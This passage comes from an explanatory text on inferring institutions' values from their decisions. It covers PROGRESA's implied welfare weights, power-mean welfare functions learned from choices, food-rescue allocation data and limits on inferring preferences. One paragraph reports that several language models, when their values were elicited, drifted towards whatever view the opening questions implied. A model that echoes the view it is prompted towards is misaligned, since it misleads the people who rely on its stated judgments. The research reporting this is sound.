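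| Each year of the head's age | −0.020 (−0.021 to −0.018) | −0.016 (−0.021 to −0.010) |
| Head finished middle school | −1.007 (−1.263 to −0.850) | −0.727 (−0.944 to −0.502) |

The first column of numbers shows which households ranked high, before accounting for gains. Being indigenous raised a household's priority by 0.606 log points, a factor of about 1.8. After accounting for gains, the implied weight on indigenous households was 0.174 log points (about 16 percent) lower than on others. In this model, indigenous households ranked high because they gained so much, and they would have ranked even higher if the policy had given every household equal weight.

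The other weights were closer to the raw priorities. A household with twice the income of another had about 12 percent less weight. A household whose head had finished middle school had about half the weight of one whose head had not. Each extra family member raised the weight by about 11 percent. PROGRESA's priority for poor and less educated families does look like favouritism in the technical sense, since their larger gains explain only part of it.

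Björkegren and colleagues also tested whether all households had equal weights. If the weights were equal and the rest of the model were right, estimates this far from equality would turn up by chance less than once in $10^{30}$ attempts.

### Whether the policy agreed with parents

The values on outcomes are harder to interpret than the weights on households, because families decide how to use the money. If a mother has already divided her budget as well as she can, the envelope theorem implies that moving a few pesos from savings to food makes her no better or worse off. Officials who shared her priorities would value giving her the cash but would not care how much of it she spent on food, so the $\beta$ for consumption would be zero. If $\beta$ is not zero, the policy is paternalistic, in the sense that officials value the outcome differently from the families themselves.

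The estimated value was 6.07 for log consumption (interval 4.04 to 7.19), −0.48 for each missed school day (−1.33 to −0.03), and −0.05 for each sick day (−0.52 to 0.56). The sick-day estimate is too imprecise to be very useful. Björkegren and colleagues strongly rejected the hypothesis that all three values were zero. About 55 percent of the programme's value came from making the payment at all, and about 45 percent came from the rise in consumption. Health and schooling together contributed less than 1 percent, although official documents listed both as aims.

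*The hidden values in government policy decisions* (VoxDev, 2026) suggests that the designers may have worried that parents were spending too little on their children, and so directed payments to families that would spend the money instead of saving it. That is possible, but the formula behind the score predicted poverty, not spending, so the high value on consumption could also be a sign that the exclusion restriction has failed.

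### A later score and a survey of residents

In 2003, the government expanded PROGRESA and changed the poverty score to give more priority to older and smaller households. Björkegren and colleagues applied the same method and the same estimates of who gained to the new score. The implied weight on indigenous households rose from −0.174 to +0.062, with an interval from 0.005 to 0.196. The weight on income moved towards zero, from −0.190 to −0.072, so the new score favoured poorer families less.

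The estimated value of consumption fell from 6.07 to 2.23. When consumption counts for less, the larger gains of indigenous households explain less of their priority, so their welfare weight has to account for more of it. The change in that weight may therefore not mean that officials had changed their minds about indigenous people.

Björkegren and colleagues surveyed 429 Mexican residents in 2023 to learn what the public wanted. They used price lists, in which a respondent repeatedly chooses which of two households should receive money as the amount offered to one of them rises. In an example from a survey for the 2022 draft, one household would receive 600 pesos per person and the other between 75 and 2,700. A respondent who switches to the second household at 300 pesos values a peso there about twice as much as a peso given to the first.

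Residents' median answers implied that they slightly favoured indigenous households, with a weight of +0.065 (interval 0.057 to 0.072), while the 1999 score implied the opposite. Like the score, residents gave less weight to educated households, but by only 0.065 log points, compared with 0.727 in the score. Their weight on income was −0.071, but the interval included zero. They shared the policy's apparent paternalism, valuing children's health more than they expected parents to.

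Surveys like this are not a fixed standard either. The 2021 survey used in the earlier drafts had about 315 respondents. In the 2022 draft, their median answers implied a slightly negative weight on indigenous households, with a standard error as large as the estimate.

### What other values would have changed

Björkegren and colleagues then started from a chosen set of values, ranked households by them, and predicted the results of paying as many households as the real programme did. In each of the last three rows below, they kept the estimated welfare weights but valued only one outcome.

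| Values behind the ranking | Priority for indigenous households (log) | Priority for higher income (log) | Average log consumption | Missed school days per child | Sick days per child |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual 1999 score | 0.606 | −0.237 | 4.803 | 0.169 | 0.645 |
| Surveyed residents' values | 2.289 | −0.344 | 4.817 | 0.162 | 0.634 |
| Equal welfare weights | 1.987 | −0.183 | 4.819 | 0.169 | 0.649 |
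| Consumption only | 2.372 | −0.375 | 4.819 | 0.172 | 0.651 |
| Schooling only | −0.114 | 0.303 | 4.798 | 0.146 | 0.641 |
| Health only | −0.023 | 0.178 | 4.794 | 0.172 | 0.600 |

Equal welfare weights would have given indigenous households far more priority than PROGRESA did. The ranking would no longer have favoured large families or those with less educated heads, and it would have favoured poor families a little less. Average consumption would have been about 1.6 percent higher, school attendance would have been the same, and sickness would have been slightly more common.

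An education minister who cared only about attendance would have put richer families first, because the payments improved attendance more in those families. This would have cut missed school days by about 14 percent. The ranking based on residents' values did slightly better than the actual score on all three averages.

The averages differ much less than the rankings, probably because most households in the sample were eligible anyway, so changing the order could replace only a minority of recipients. However, the choice of values could decide whether a family near the cut-off received anything.

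### How firm the result for indigenous households is

The finding that PROGRESA valued indigenous households less than others is not robust. When Björkegren and colleagues measured consumption in pesos instead of logarithms, the implied weight on indigenous households became positive. It was also positive when they used only the list of eligible households and ignored the order within it, although the interval then came close to including zero. The finding that PROGRESA's priorities exaggerate its favour towards indigenous households is fairly robust, because in both cases the weight was still smaller, relative to the weights on other characteristics, than the ranking alone would suggest.

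The weight also turned positive in variants that avoided the exclusion restriction by fixing the value of an outcome in advance. These variants gave consumption much less value than the main estimate of 6.07, which can change whether a family appears favoured even when the ranking and the gains stay the same. Suppose we can explain the ranking of the two earlier families, whose consumption would rise by 0.10 and 0.25 log points, only if the second contributes 1.3 times as much as the first. At a value of 6.07, the second family's gains alone would make its contribution 1.57 times as large, so its welfare weight must be about 0.83 and it appears disfavoured. At a value of 1, its gains would make the contribution only 1.14 times as large, so the weight must be about 1.14 and the family appears favoured.

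The choice between pesos and logarithms matters because it can change who gains more. A 10 percent rise in consumption is the same gain for everyone in logarithms, but in pesos it is 20 for someone who consumes 200 a month and 40 for someone who consumes 400. An appendix to the 2022 draft shows that weights estimated from gains in pesos also reflect any difference in how much good a peso does for different groups, so a group may get a higher weight only because it is poor. Logarithms therefore seem the better choice, but using them still requires an assumption about how much good money does.

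The study's drafts show how much such choices matter. In the first draft of *(Machine) Learning what Policymakers Value*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2021) measured consumption in pesos and included families without young children. They found that indigenous households gained less than others and had a higher welfare weight (+0.116, standard error 0.099). The 2022 draft used logarithms and kept only families with children in both age groups. This time, indigenous households gained more than others and had a welfare weight 11.7 percent lower. Björkegren and colleagues wrote in that draft's abstract that these households "were in fact assigned a lower welfare weight". In the published abstract, they wrote only that the programme "did not actually assign them a higher welfare weight", which is a better summary of the evidence.

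The published results changed little with the other variations, which were different sets of household characteristics, a correction for measurement error, and causal forests, a machine-learning method that searches for groups with unusually large or small treatment effects. But the interval from −0.225 to −0.042 covers only the uncertainty within one model, so someone who saw it alone might think the sign was settled.

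### From a value audit to an AI system

In their VoxDev article, the three economists call a table of implied weights and values a value audit. A government could audit a proposal before adopting it and change the ranking if the implied values looked wrong. A charity could audit a government's plan to distribute vaccines without the government's permission and present the results at a public hearing. An audit could also work for a ranking produced by an AI system, since it requires only the ranking, the characteristics of the people in it and an estimate of how much each would gain.

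Those estimates are the hard part and usually require a large randomised pilot. The auditor must also choose which outcomes and characteristics to include. If a policy is biased against an ethnic group and the auditor leaves ethnicity out, the bias may look like a preference about income. Some institutions also have other aims. An employer usually wants the applicants who will perform best, not those who would benefit most from the job, so an audit of hiring would have to use predicted performance instead of treatment effects.

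A weight with an uncertain sign can still be useful in an audit. If a critic accused PROGRESA of ethnic favouritism, an auditor could use the weight to show that the priority for indigenous households might have an innocent explanation, and people could then argue about the assumptions. An AI system that used the same weight to allocate aid would apply it to every family, and the families would probably never see the assumptions behind it.

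If a developer copied the figure of −0.174 into such a system, the system would rank an indigenous family below a non-indigenous family with equal gains. If the developer instead used the figure from the version of the study that measured consumption in pesos rather than logarithms, the system would rank the indigenous family first. No Mexican official chose between pesos and logarithms, and officials drew up the original score before anyone had measured the gains.

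The figure also makes sense only alongside the rest of its model. If the developer's system measured gains in pesos, it might show smaller gains for indigenous families, as the 2021 draft did. It would then discount those gains by a further 16 percent, and could rank indigenous families behind similar non-indigenous families, though PROGRESA had put them well ahead. A developer who wants to reproduce PROGRESA's priorities would have to copy the welfare weights, the values placed on outcomes and the measure of consumption together.

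A sensible precaution is to run the system with the weights from each plausible version of the model. If the same families receive aid every time, the disagreement about the sign hardly matters. If the recipients change, the past decisions don't settle how to treat indigenous families, and somebody has to decide that openly. The weights on income, household size and schooling mostly kept their signs across versions, so a developer could rely more on those signs. But these weights too were estimated from families with young children in poor Mexican villages in the late 1990s, and Björkegren and colleagues caution that they may not hold for the rest of Mexico.

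## Learning an aggregation rule from choices between options

The studies of tax schedules and PROGRESA estimate the weight given to each kind of person. But an official may also care about how evenly an option spreads its benefits, whoever receives them. In *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024), Pardeshi and colleagues try to learn both the weights and this concern for evenness from a policymaker's past decisions. They assume that each decision was a choice between options, and that we know how much utility each person would get from each option. The unknown is the rule the policymaker used to combine those utilities into one score.

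### Power means

They look for the rule among the power means, a family of averages with a single parameter $p$. For $d$ people with positive utilities, and weights that add up to 1, an option's score is

$$M_p = \left(w_1u_1^p + w_2u_2^p + \dots + w_du_d^p\right)^{1/p}$$

With $p = 1$ the score is a weighted average of utilities, which ranks options the same way as the utilitarian rule, a weighted sum. Lowering $p$ makes low utilities matter more, and as $p$ falls towards minus infinity the score approaches the utility of the worst-off person. At $p = 0$ the formula would divide by zero, so economists use the value it approaches as $p$ nears zero. This value, called Nash welfare, is the product of everyone's utilities, each raised to the power of that person's weight.

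As $p$ rises towards infinity, only the best-off person matters. Pardeshi and colleagues label this extreme "egalitarian", which must be a slip. *Optimal Voting* (2026) calls it maximax, says it largely represents unfairness, and includes it mainly because it is a special case of the power mean.

Suppose a policymaker must choose between two options for two people, (4, 1) and (2, 2). The second option scores 2 under every power mean. The first option's score depends on $p$ and the weights.

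| $p$ | Rule | Score of (4, 1) with equal weights | Weight on the first person above which (4, 1) wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| −∞ | Worst-off person | 1 | It never wins |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 1.6 | 2/3 |
| 0 | Nash | 2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | Utilitarian | 2.5 | 1/3 |
| ∞ | Best-off person | 4 | It always wins |

With equal weights, then, (4, 1) wins at $p = 1$, ties at $p = 0$ and loses at $p = -1$.

In earlier sections, a person's welfare weight was the value of giving them one more unit. Under a power mean, that value is proportional to $w_iu_i^{p-1}$, so it depends on the person's situation as well as on $w_i$. If $u = (4, 1)$ and the two $w_i$ are equal, a unit for the second person counts the same as a unit for the first at $p = 1$, 4 times as much at $p = 0$, and 16 times as much at $p = -1$. A person can therefore have a high welfare weight because the policymaker favours them or only because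 they are badly off.

The argument for using this family is axiomatic. In *Revisiting Fair-PAC Learning and the Axioms of Cardinal Welfare*, Cousins (2023) shows that a short list of reasonable requirements leads to the weighted power means, with $p$ no higher than 1 for a measure of welfare. Pardeshi and colleagues also allow $p$ above 1, where the measure favors inequality. With equal weights and $p = 2$, for example, (3, 1) scores higher than (2, 2). Allowing this seems right for describing institutions, since some may favor inequality.

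The family requires utilities with a meaningful zero, which is a strong demand on the data. Add 10 to every utility in the example, and the options become (14, 11) and (12, 12). At $p = -1$ the unequal option now wins, 12.32 to 12, although nobody's gains or losses have changed. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) lists which rules different kinds of utility data permit under standard axioms. We can use only the utilitarian sum if we can compare the sizes of people's gains but not how well off they are. If we can compare only how well off they are, we have to judge each option by its worst-off or best-off person. The values of $p$ in between require utilities whose ratios are meaningful, like those of weights or distances.

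### Favouritism or dislike of inequality

If we see the policymaker choose (4, 1) over (2, 2), we might conclude that she doesn't much mind inequality. With equal weights, $p$ would have to be above 0. But she may mind it a great deal and favour the first person. At $p = -1$, with a weight of $w$ on the first person, the score of (4, 1) is

$$\frac{1}{w/4 + (1-w)} = \frac{1}{1 - \tfrac{3}{4}w}$$

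which is more than 2 whenever $w$ is above 2/3. In fact the choice is compatible with any finite $p$, as long as the first person's weight is above $1/(1+2^p)$.

We learn more if she must also make the mirror-image choice, between (1, 4) and (2, 2). If she takes the unequal option again, $p$ must be above 0, because favouring the first person cannot explain a choice that helps the second. If she takes (2, 2) instead, the first person must have more than half of the weight, but $p$ could still be any finite number.

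We could then find the weight from small departures from equality, because $p$ hardly matters when two people are almost equally well off. If she would let the second person lose up to about 0.02 from (2, 2) so that the first could gain 0.01, the first person's weight is about twice the second's, which puts $w$ at 2/3. We could then find $p$ by asking which equal option she considers as good as (4, 1). It would be (2, 2) if $p$ is −1, about (2.5, 2.5) if $p$ is 0, and (3, 3) if $p$ is 1. An institution's records may not contain such convenient choices.

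### How many choices it takes

Pardeshi and colleagues study two versions of the learning problem. In the first, the policymaker gives every option a welfare score, and the algorithm searches for the power mean that comes closest to those scores. Pardeshi and colleagues acknowledge that few policymakers would write down such numbers. In the second, the algorithm receives only the policymaker's choices between pairs of options, and it searches for the power mean that mispredicts the fewest of them.

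They then work out how the amount of data needed grows with the number of people, $d$.

| Data | Growth with known weights | Growth with unknown weights |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare scores | None | $d \log d$ |
| Choices without errors | $\log d$ | $d \log d$ |
| Choices, each wrong with probability $\rho$ | $\log d/(1-2\rho)^2$ | $d \log d/(1-2\rho)^2$ |
| Choices with more errors when options are close | None | $d \log d$ |

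The difference between the two columns is very large. Going from 10 people to 1,000 triples $\log d$ but multiplies $d \log d$ by 300. (The last row uses a different measure of error, which gives credit for well-judged probabilities, so it isn't directly comparable with the two rows above it.)

Known weights make the problem easy because only $p$ can vary. As $p$ increases from minus infinity to infinity, the preferred option in any pair changes at most $2d-1$ times. With two people and four pairs, there are at most 12 changes in total, and so at most 13 different sets of choices. But there are 16 possible ways to choose from four pairs, so some sets of choices fit no power mean with those weights. As the number of pairs grows, the share of possible sets that a power mean could fit becomes tiny, so a power mean that fits a long record of decisions is unlikely to do so by accident.

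Unknown weights add another parameter to estimate for every person. Pardeshi and colleagues warn that the computation could be impractical for a country of 100 million people. Björkegren and colleagues avoided this problem in the PROGRESA study by giving similar families the same weight.

These results describe growth rates, and the guarantees behind them are very conservative. Suppose we want 95 percent confidence that, for a group of 18 people, the learned rule's error rate is at most 10 percentage points above that of the best power mean. This requires about 4 million comparisons with known weights and about 300 million with unknown weights, according to the formula for error-free choices. The formula covers the worst possible mix of decisions, and the algorithm needed far less data in simulations.

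### Errors in the record

The two kinds of error in the table come from different models of how errors enter a record. In the simpler model, every choice has the same probability $\rho$ of being reversed in the record. If a quarter of the choices are wrong, the algorithm needs 4 times as much data as it would without errors, and if 40 percent are wrong, it needs 25 times as much. This model assumes that we know $\rho$ or can estimate it.

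The other model has more errors when two options are nearly as good as each other. The probability that the policymaker prefers option $u$ to option $v$ is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\tau(\log M_p(u) - \log M_p(v))}}$$

where a higher $\tau$ means more reliable choices. A utilitarian with equal weights gives (4, 1) a score of 2.5 and (2, 2) a score of 2. With $\tau = 1$ she picks the better option 56 percent of the time, and with $\tau = 10$ about 90 percent of the time. The algorithm estimates $\tau$ along with $p$ and the weights.

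In both models, errors do not systematically favour anyone, so if an official consistently underestimated how much rural people gain from a bus service, the algorithm would produce a low weight for rural people.

Pardeshi and colleagues tested the second model on artificial groups of 5, 10, 25 and 50 people. On average, only 71 percent of the choices in the training data were correct. With known weights, the learned rule still predicted more than 93 percent of the policymaker's error-free choices. With unknown weights, it did worse in larger groups, roughly as the $d \log d$ formula predicts, but its accuracy was high with enough data.

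### The food-allocation experiment

For a more realistic test, Pardeshi and colleagues used data from 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh. Shops and caterers call it when they have surplus food, and volunteers drive the food to places such as pantries and shelters. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues had worked with the nonprofit's staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations to design an algorithm for allocating donations, described in *WeBuildAI* (2019).

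In one-hour sessions, each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should receive a donation. The questions gave eight facts about each option, including the driving time, the neighbourhood's poverty rate and the number of weeks since the last delivery. Lee and colleagues used each participant's answers to fit a formula that could score any organisation. They then tested 14 of these formulas on 50 new questions. The formulas predicted 83 percent of answers on average, but the least accurate predicted only 56 percent, barely better than chance.

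Pardeshi and colleagues treated the scores from 18 participants' formulas as utilities, so sending a donation to a particular pantry would give each participant some amount of utility. They simulated a policymaker instead of using the nonprofit's real decisions. To do this, they fixed a value of $p$ and a random set of weights, calculated what someone with that rule would decide, and added errors. Then they checked whether the algorithm could recover the rule. It tried 71 values of $p$ from −3.5 to 3.5, searched for the best weights at each one, and kept the best combination.

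When the made-up policymaker scored options, the algorithm did very well. The true $p$ was 2.72, and the average estimate stayed between about 2.6 and 2.9 with 50 to 800 scored options. Choices were harder to learn from. In that test the true $p$ was −1.62, and the estimates ranged from roughly −0.5 to −2.5, depending on the amount of data and the error rate. The weights and predictions improved steadily with more data and fewer errors, but the estimate of $p$ was less reliable. When Pardeshi and colleagues repeated the test with a true $p$ of +1.62, the estimates became more stable as errors became rarer. They suspect that changing $p$ has less effect on how well the rule fits when $p$ is negative.

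These results are encouraging about the algorithm, but they come from a simulated policymaker designed to use a power mean. Rosenfeld and Xu call simulation a useful intermediate step in this kind of research and argue that the eventual goal should be testing under real conditions.

The utilities are also unusual because they measure opinions about allocation rather than benefits. A participant's score for a pantry measures how strongly that participant thinks the pantry should get the food. The people who eat the food have no utilities in the data. Lee and colleagues left them out because they seldom know where their food comes from and the nonprofit had no contact details for them, and relied on the pantries' staff to represent them. A weight in this experiment is therefore closer to a share of the vote than to a welfare weight. Lee and colleagues had asked participants directly what those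 shares should be, and on average participants gave 46 percent to the nonprofit's staff, 24 percent to recipient organisations, 19 percent to volunteers and 11 percent to donors.

Another problem is that $p$ depends on where zero is, as the example with 10 added to every utility showed. Answers about which pantry should get a donation show how far apart two pantries are in someone's view, but not where zero is.

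Learning from the dispatchers' real decisions would have been a harder test. When they matched donations by hand, 20 percent of recipient organisations received 70 percent of donations. Lee and colleagues attributed this to habits such as choosing recently used organisations, which could easily be misread as favouritism when training an algorithm. Imitating the dispatchers would also have given a less equal distribution and longer drives than following participants' views. Lee and colleagues ran the algorithm built from those views on 1,760 past donations and measured equality with the Gini index, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 100. The algorithm scored 42, compared with 68 for the dispatchers, and its typical trip was 5.5 miles instead of 6.15.

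### Predicting choices and recovering the rule

The guarantees that Pardeshi and colleagues prove are about prediction. With enough data, the learned rule will probably predict new choices almost as well as the best power mean, if the new choices come from the same distribution as the old ones. It can do this even with the wrong weights or the wrong $p$.

Suppose that an official divides a transport budget between a city and a rural district of equal size. Every unequal project on her desk brings the city four times as much benefit as the district, as in (4, 1), and the alternatives benefit both equally. Her record fits a rule with equal weights and $p = 1$. It fits a rule with $p = -1$ and a weight of 0.8 on the city just as well, because

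$$\frac{1}{0.8/4 + 0.2/1} = 2.5$$

and 2.5 is also the score of (4, 1) under the first rule. Doubling a project's benefits doubles its score under both rules, so they agree about every project of this kind, however large. Even a million such decisions could not tell us whether she is indifferent to inequality or dislikes it but favours the city.

Mathematical work on preferences has reached similar conclusions without assuming power means. *Preference Identification* (2018) argues that an estimate based on a large but finite set of choices can be far from the person's true preferences, even where an infinite set would determine them exactly. A later version, *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (2019), gives conditions on the preferences and the choices under which the estimate approaches the true preferences. Assuming a power mean helps a lot because it leaves fewer possibilities to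 rule out. But if the policymaker's rule isn't a power mean, the estimate is only guaranteed to come close to the best power mean, which may not be a very good match.

People may not want the model of their values that best predicts their answers. Lee and colleagues asked participants to write their own scoring systems, then to choose between that system and the formula fitted to their answers. For the director of a shelter and food pantry, the fitted formula predicted 90 percent of his answers and his own system predicted 76 percent. He chose his own system because he thought policy should follow from principles and did not trust his case-by-case answers. A staff member's answers gave the most weight to driving time, while the system she wrote put more emphasis on poverty and income. She found her own system appealing but chose the formula because she thought it was closer to what mattered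 in practice. An institution's records contain only case-by-case decisions, with no self-written system to compare them against.

### Asking better questions

Anyone who can still question the policymaker can learn $p$ much faster. In *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation*, Becquey, Cousins and colleagues (2026) choose each question based on the previous answers, much like a binary search. When the weights were known, their method needed about 10 questions on average and never more than 25. It measures accuracy by how much the scores could differ, so it doesn't ask questions just to distinguish values of $p$ that lead to almost the same scores.

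Becquey and colleagues tried the method on four language models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 4, with dilemmas about matters such as disaster relief. The answers depended on where the search began. When it started from the utilitarian rule, all four models ended up close to utilitarian in the disaster scenario. When it started from the rule that counts only whoever suffers most, they tended to end up more egalitarian. Becquey and colleagues suggest that the models were going along with whatever view the first questions seemed to imply. These models are no longer current, but the result is a reason for caution, because the method assumes that there is a stable $p$ to find.

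A more basic obstacle for AI developers is that ordinary training feedback doesn't include anyone's utilities. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that if each person compares only one pair of responses, developers cannot tell from the data which response a more egalitarian rule would favour. Suppose that 60 percent of people prefer one style of answer on medical questions and 60 percent prefer it on legal ones. With one comparison per person, we can't tell whether the same 40 percent lose out both times. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out how common each type of person is, and a developer could then apply any social welfare function to those types.

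Pardeshi and colleagues list the assumption of known utilities among their limitations. *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation* (Pardeshi, Foubert and Singh, 2026) drops that assumption but takes the social welfare function as given. In one of its examples, a school district repeatedly allots a few tutoring places among its students and learns from the results who benefits. The algorithm estimates students' benefits optimistically while it has little data about them, and its average shortfall from the best possible allocation shrinks towards zero over time. Together, the two papers suggest how a system might learn both the rule and the benefits, though neither paper does both.

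The later paper also covers two other families of rules. Under a Kolm rule, adding the same amount to everyone's utility never changes the ranking, so the problem with zero does not arise. Under a Gini rule, a person's weight depends on their rank from worst-off to best-off. A policymaker could reasonably follow either kind of rule, and an algorithm limited to power means would describe her rule imperfectly.

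### Using the rule in a new domain

The guarantees do not cover imitating a policymaker in other domains, because decisions there come from a different distribution. Suppose the transport official's rule is used in a system that plans flood defences, where the unequal projects mostly protect the rural district, as in (1, 4). The rule with equal weights and $p = 1$ still gives 2.5 and approves the project over (2, 2). The rule that favours the city gives 1.18 and rejects it. The two rules had agreed on every transport decision, so a developer who picked the wrong one could not have learned of the mistake from those decisions.

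Even a correctly recovered $p$ may not be right for another domain, because people's dislike of inequality seems to vary with what is unequal. Economists often measure this dislike on a scale equivalent to $1 - p$, where 0 means indifference and higher numbers mean stronger dislike. Costa-Font and Cowell (2025), in *Specific egalitarianism?*, surveyed people in England and found averages of about 0.8 for health and between 0.8 and 1.5 for income. Differences of this size can change which option is preferred. With equal weights, (4, 1) scores 2.10 at 0.8 but only 1.78 at 1.5, while (2, 2) scores 2 at both.

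Measured aversion to inequality can depend more on how researchers ask than on the domain, such as income or life satisfaction. Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, asked 2,068 British adults how valuable it is to raise someone's life satisfaction by one point from different starting levels. The median answers gave an aversion of 0.48, which makes a rise from 9 to 10 worth about half as much as a rise from 2 to 3. For income, they report that earlier studies found 0.1 to 0.5 when people judged transfers from richer to poorer, but 1 to more than 3 when people compared whole societies. Some of the aversion to unequal incomes may reflect a belief that money does the rich less good. A system that applied this aversion to utilities would then count that belief twice, because utilities already account for the smaller benefit.

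A rule that predicts decisions accurately can still be unfair. Pardeshi and colleagues argue that considering only power means reduces the ethical risk of imitating a policymaker with a wrong model, because the family follows from sensible axioms. But this would be a weak safeguard when the weights can vary, because one of those axioms, symmetry, holds only if everyone has equal weight. Symmetry requires that an option's score stay the same if two people swap places. A housing office that gave applicants from one ethnic group a hundredth of the weight it gave everyone else would still be using a power mean, and the algorithm could learn to predict its decisions almost perfectly.

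## What past decisions cannot tell apart

Suppose an algorithm can predict almost every decision of that housing office, and its model gives one ethnic group's interests a hundredth of the weight it gives everyone else's. The officials may care very little about families in that group, or they may wrongly believe that the families would turn the flats down. They may keep losing the families' forms, or a law may bar most of the families from public housing. All of these explanations fit the record, and a developer who wants to copy or correct the office needs to know which is true.

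### Values and beliefs

The clinic in the opening example seemed to weigh A's healthy years 2.5 to 3.5 times as heavily as B's. That assumed the clinic expected A to gain 2 years. If it expected A to gain 5, the same two decisions give

$$5w_A \ge 5w_B \quad \text{and} \quad 7w_B \ge 5w_A, \quad \text{so} \quad 1 \le \frac{w_A}{w_B} \le 1.4$$

and equal weights explain everything that the clinic did. Each choice depends on a patient's weight multiplied by the expected gain, so doubling one and halving the other changes nothing that we can observe.

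The same ambiguity arises when judges decide which defendants to release before trial. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) counts both racial preferences and inaccurate stereotypes as racial bias. It uses the nearly random assignment of judges to cases to measure how differently judges treat white and Black defendants with the same risk of misconduct. This method detects discrimination whatever its source, so it can give the same result for a judge who dislikes Black defendants and one who overestimates their risk. Better forecasts might correct the overestimate but would do nothing about the dislike.

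*Tax-Benefit Revealed Social Preferences* (Bourguignon and Spadaro, 2005) illustrates this problem in France. It applied the inverse-optimum method to a 1995 household survey, using two values for the elasticity of labour supply, which is the percentage by which people work more when the pay they keep from an extra hour rises by one percent. At 0.1, the implied weights were positive and fell with income. At 0.5, the average weight on roughly the richest 8 percent of single workers was negative. This result depended on counting health insurance contributions as a tax. The contributions redistribute income because they take about the same share of everyone's pay, while everyone gets roughly the same cover. Negative weights appeared once the elasticity passed about 0.35 with the contributions included, or about 0.75 without them.

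Bourguignon and Spadaro offer three explanations for the negative weights. The state may have wanted rich people to have less, it may have underestimated how much people respond to taxes, or it may not have been maximising anything. They think underestimation is the least likely. But a low estimate would have been quite reasonable, at least for men, because the French studies they cite found elasticities of 0.1 to 0.2 for men and about 0.5 for married women.

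Implied weights for the United States were also sensitive to the elasticity. An economist needs the elasticity the government believed in to learn what it values, but the true elasticity to learn whether a reform could benefit everyone. If French officials believed the elasticity was 0.1 and it was actually 0.5, the positive weights calculated from 0.1 describe their values, and the negative weights calculated from 0.5 show that their tax system was wasteful.

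Sometimes we can find out what an institution believed. A finance ministry's revenue forecast for a tax change implies some response from taxpayers, and a clinic may have written down its prognoses. Knowing the chooser's goal also helps. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes research on professional tennis players, who presumably serve to win the game. Because the goal is known, researchers could work out from where the players served how they thought serve direction affected their chances of winning. A public institution's goal is seldom so clear.

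Economists often assume instead that people's beliefs match the facts. The PROGRESA study relies on a similar assumption, because it used gains that researchers measured after officials had drawn up the first poverty score. If the officials had expected indigenous families to gain no more than others, their decision to rank those families high would look much more like favouritism. A more direct test is to give an institution better information and see whether its decisions change. If the clinic learns that A will gain only 2 years and still treats A ahead of B, a mistaken prognosis no longer explains its choice.

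### Values and mistakes

An institution can also know the facts and still choose badly by its own standards. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes behaviour as the result of a reward function, which is what the chooser wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes the chooser's skill and biases. The paper proves that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable planner.

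Three extreme explanations fit the clinic's behaviour equally well. A rational clinic might want only to make the decisions it makes. An anti-rational clinic might want the opposite and always pick the worst option by its own standards. An indifferent clinic might want nothing and follow a fixed routine. All three would act identically in every situation, so watching for longer would not help to tell them apart. Armstrong and Mindermann add that someone who tries to serve a chooser without knowing its reward function cannot rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

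Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when several theories fit the data, doesn't help here. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any program that explains the clinic's decisions by its wants and biases can also generate those decisions, and a few more lines turn them into the rational explanation ("want exactly this") or the indifferent one ("do this whatever you want"). These two explanations are therefore never much longer than the shortest explanation of any kind. To turn the most sensible account into an anti-rational one, we need only put a minus sign in front of the wants and another in front of the planner.

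They also conjecture that the sensible account is much longer than the extreme ones, because it must describe every bias in detail. For example, it would have to specify why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This part of the argument is less convincing, because human behaviour is complicated too, and a long account of wants and biases might still be the shortest way to generate it. But even then, the sensible account would be only a couple of symbols shorter than its anti-rational twin, which is a poor reason to trust it more.

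Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of inferring values. People judge each other's aims every day and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. One might be that people are usually fairly good at getting what they want. That would rule out the anti-rational clinic, but it wouldn't settle more ordinary disputes, such as whether the clinic rarely treats people who apply by letter because it cares less about them or because it is slow to open its post.

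In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested how much such assumptions help. They simulated choosers, some with a flaw such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, who moved around small grids in search of rewards. They used algorithms to infer the choosers' goals from their movements, then measured how much of the available reward someone would collect by pursuing the inferred goals.

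| What the algorithm assumed | Average share of the reward |
|---|---|
| The chooser is perfectly rational | 67% |
| The chooser is rational apart from random errors | 80% |
| The chooser is close to rational, with flaws to be learned | 86% |
| The chooser's goals are known in some tasks, with flaws to be learned | 90% |
| Flaws to be learned, with neither of the last two assumptions | 3% |

The algorithm in the bottom row predicted the choosers' moves in new grids better than the others, but it had learned almost nothing useful about their goals. Shah and colleagues call their findings mixed because learning the choosers' flaws required a neural network that planned only approximately. When the chooser was rational, an exact model of rational choice recovered 98 percent of the reward, while the learned models recovered about 87 percent.

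Another approach is to look at how the chooser reached the decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice has a very strong hand in a poker game against Bob. Bob can beat her only if he holds two particular cards, but he is playing very confidently. Alice matches his bet. She may want to win his money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter him by losing and take his confidence as a sign that he has the cards. Her call fits both goals, even though they are opposites. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether her code calculated the odds or studied Bob's behaviour.

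An institution is easier to inspect than a brain because it often writes down its formulas and reasons. PROGRESA's formula, for example, contained no estimate of who would gain most. But Armstrong and Mindermann warn that inspection works only if the labels in the code mean what they appear to. A variable called "need" in an agency's formula may measure only how many forms a family has filled in.

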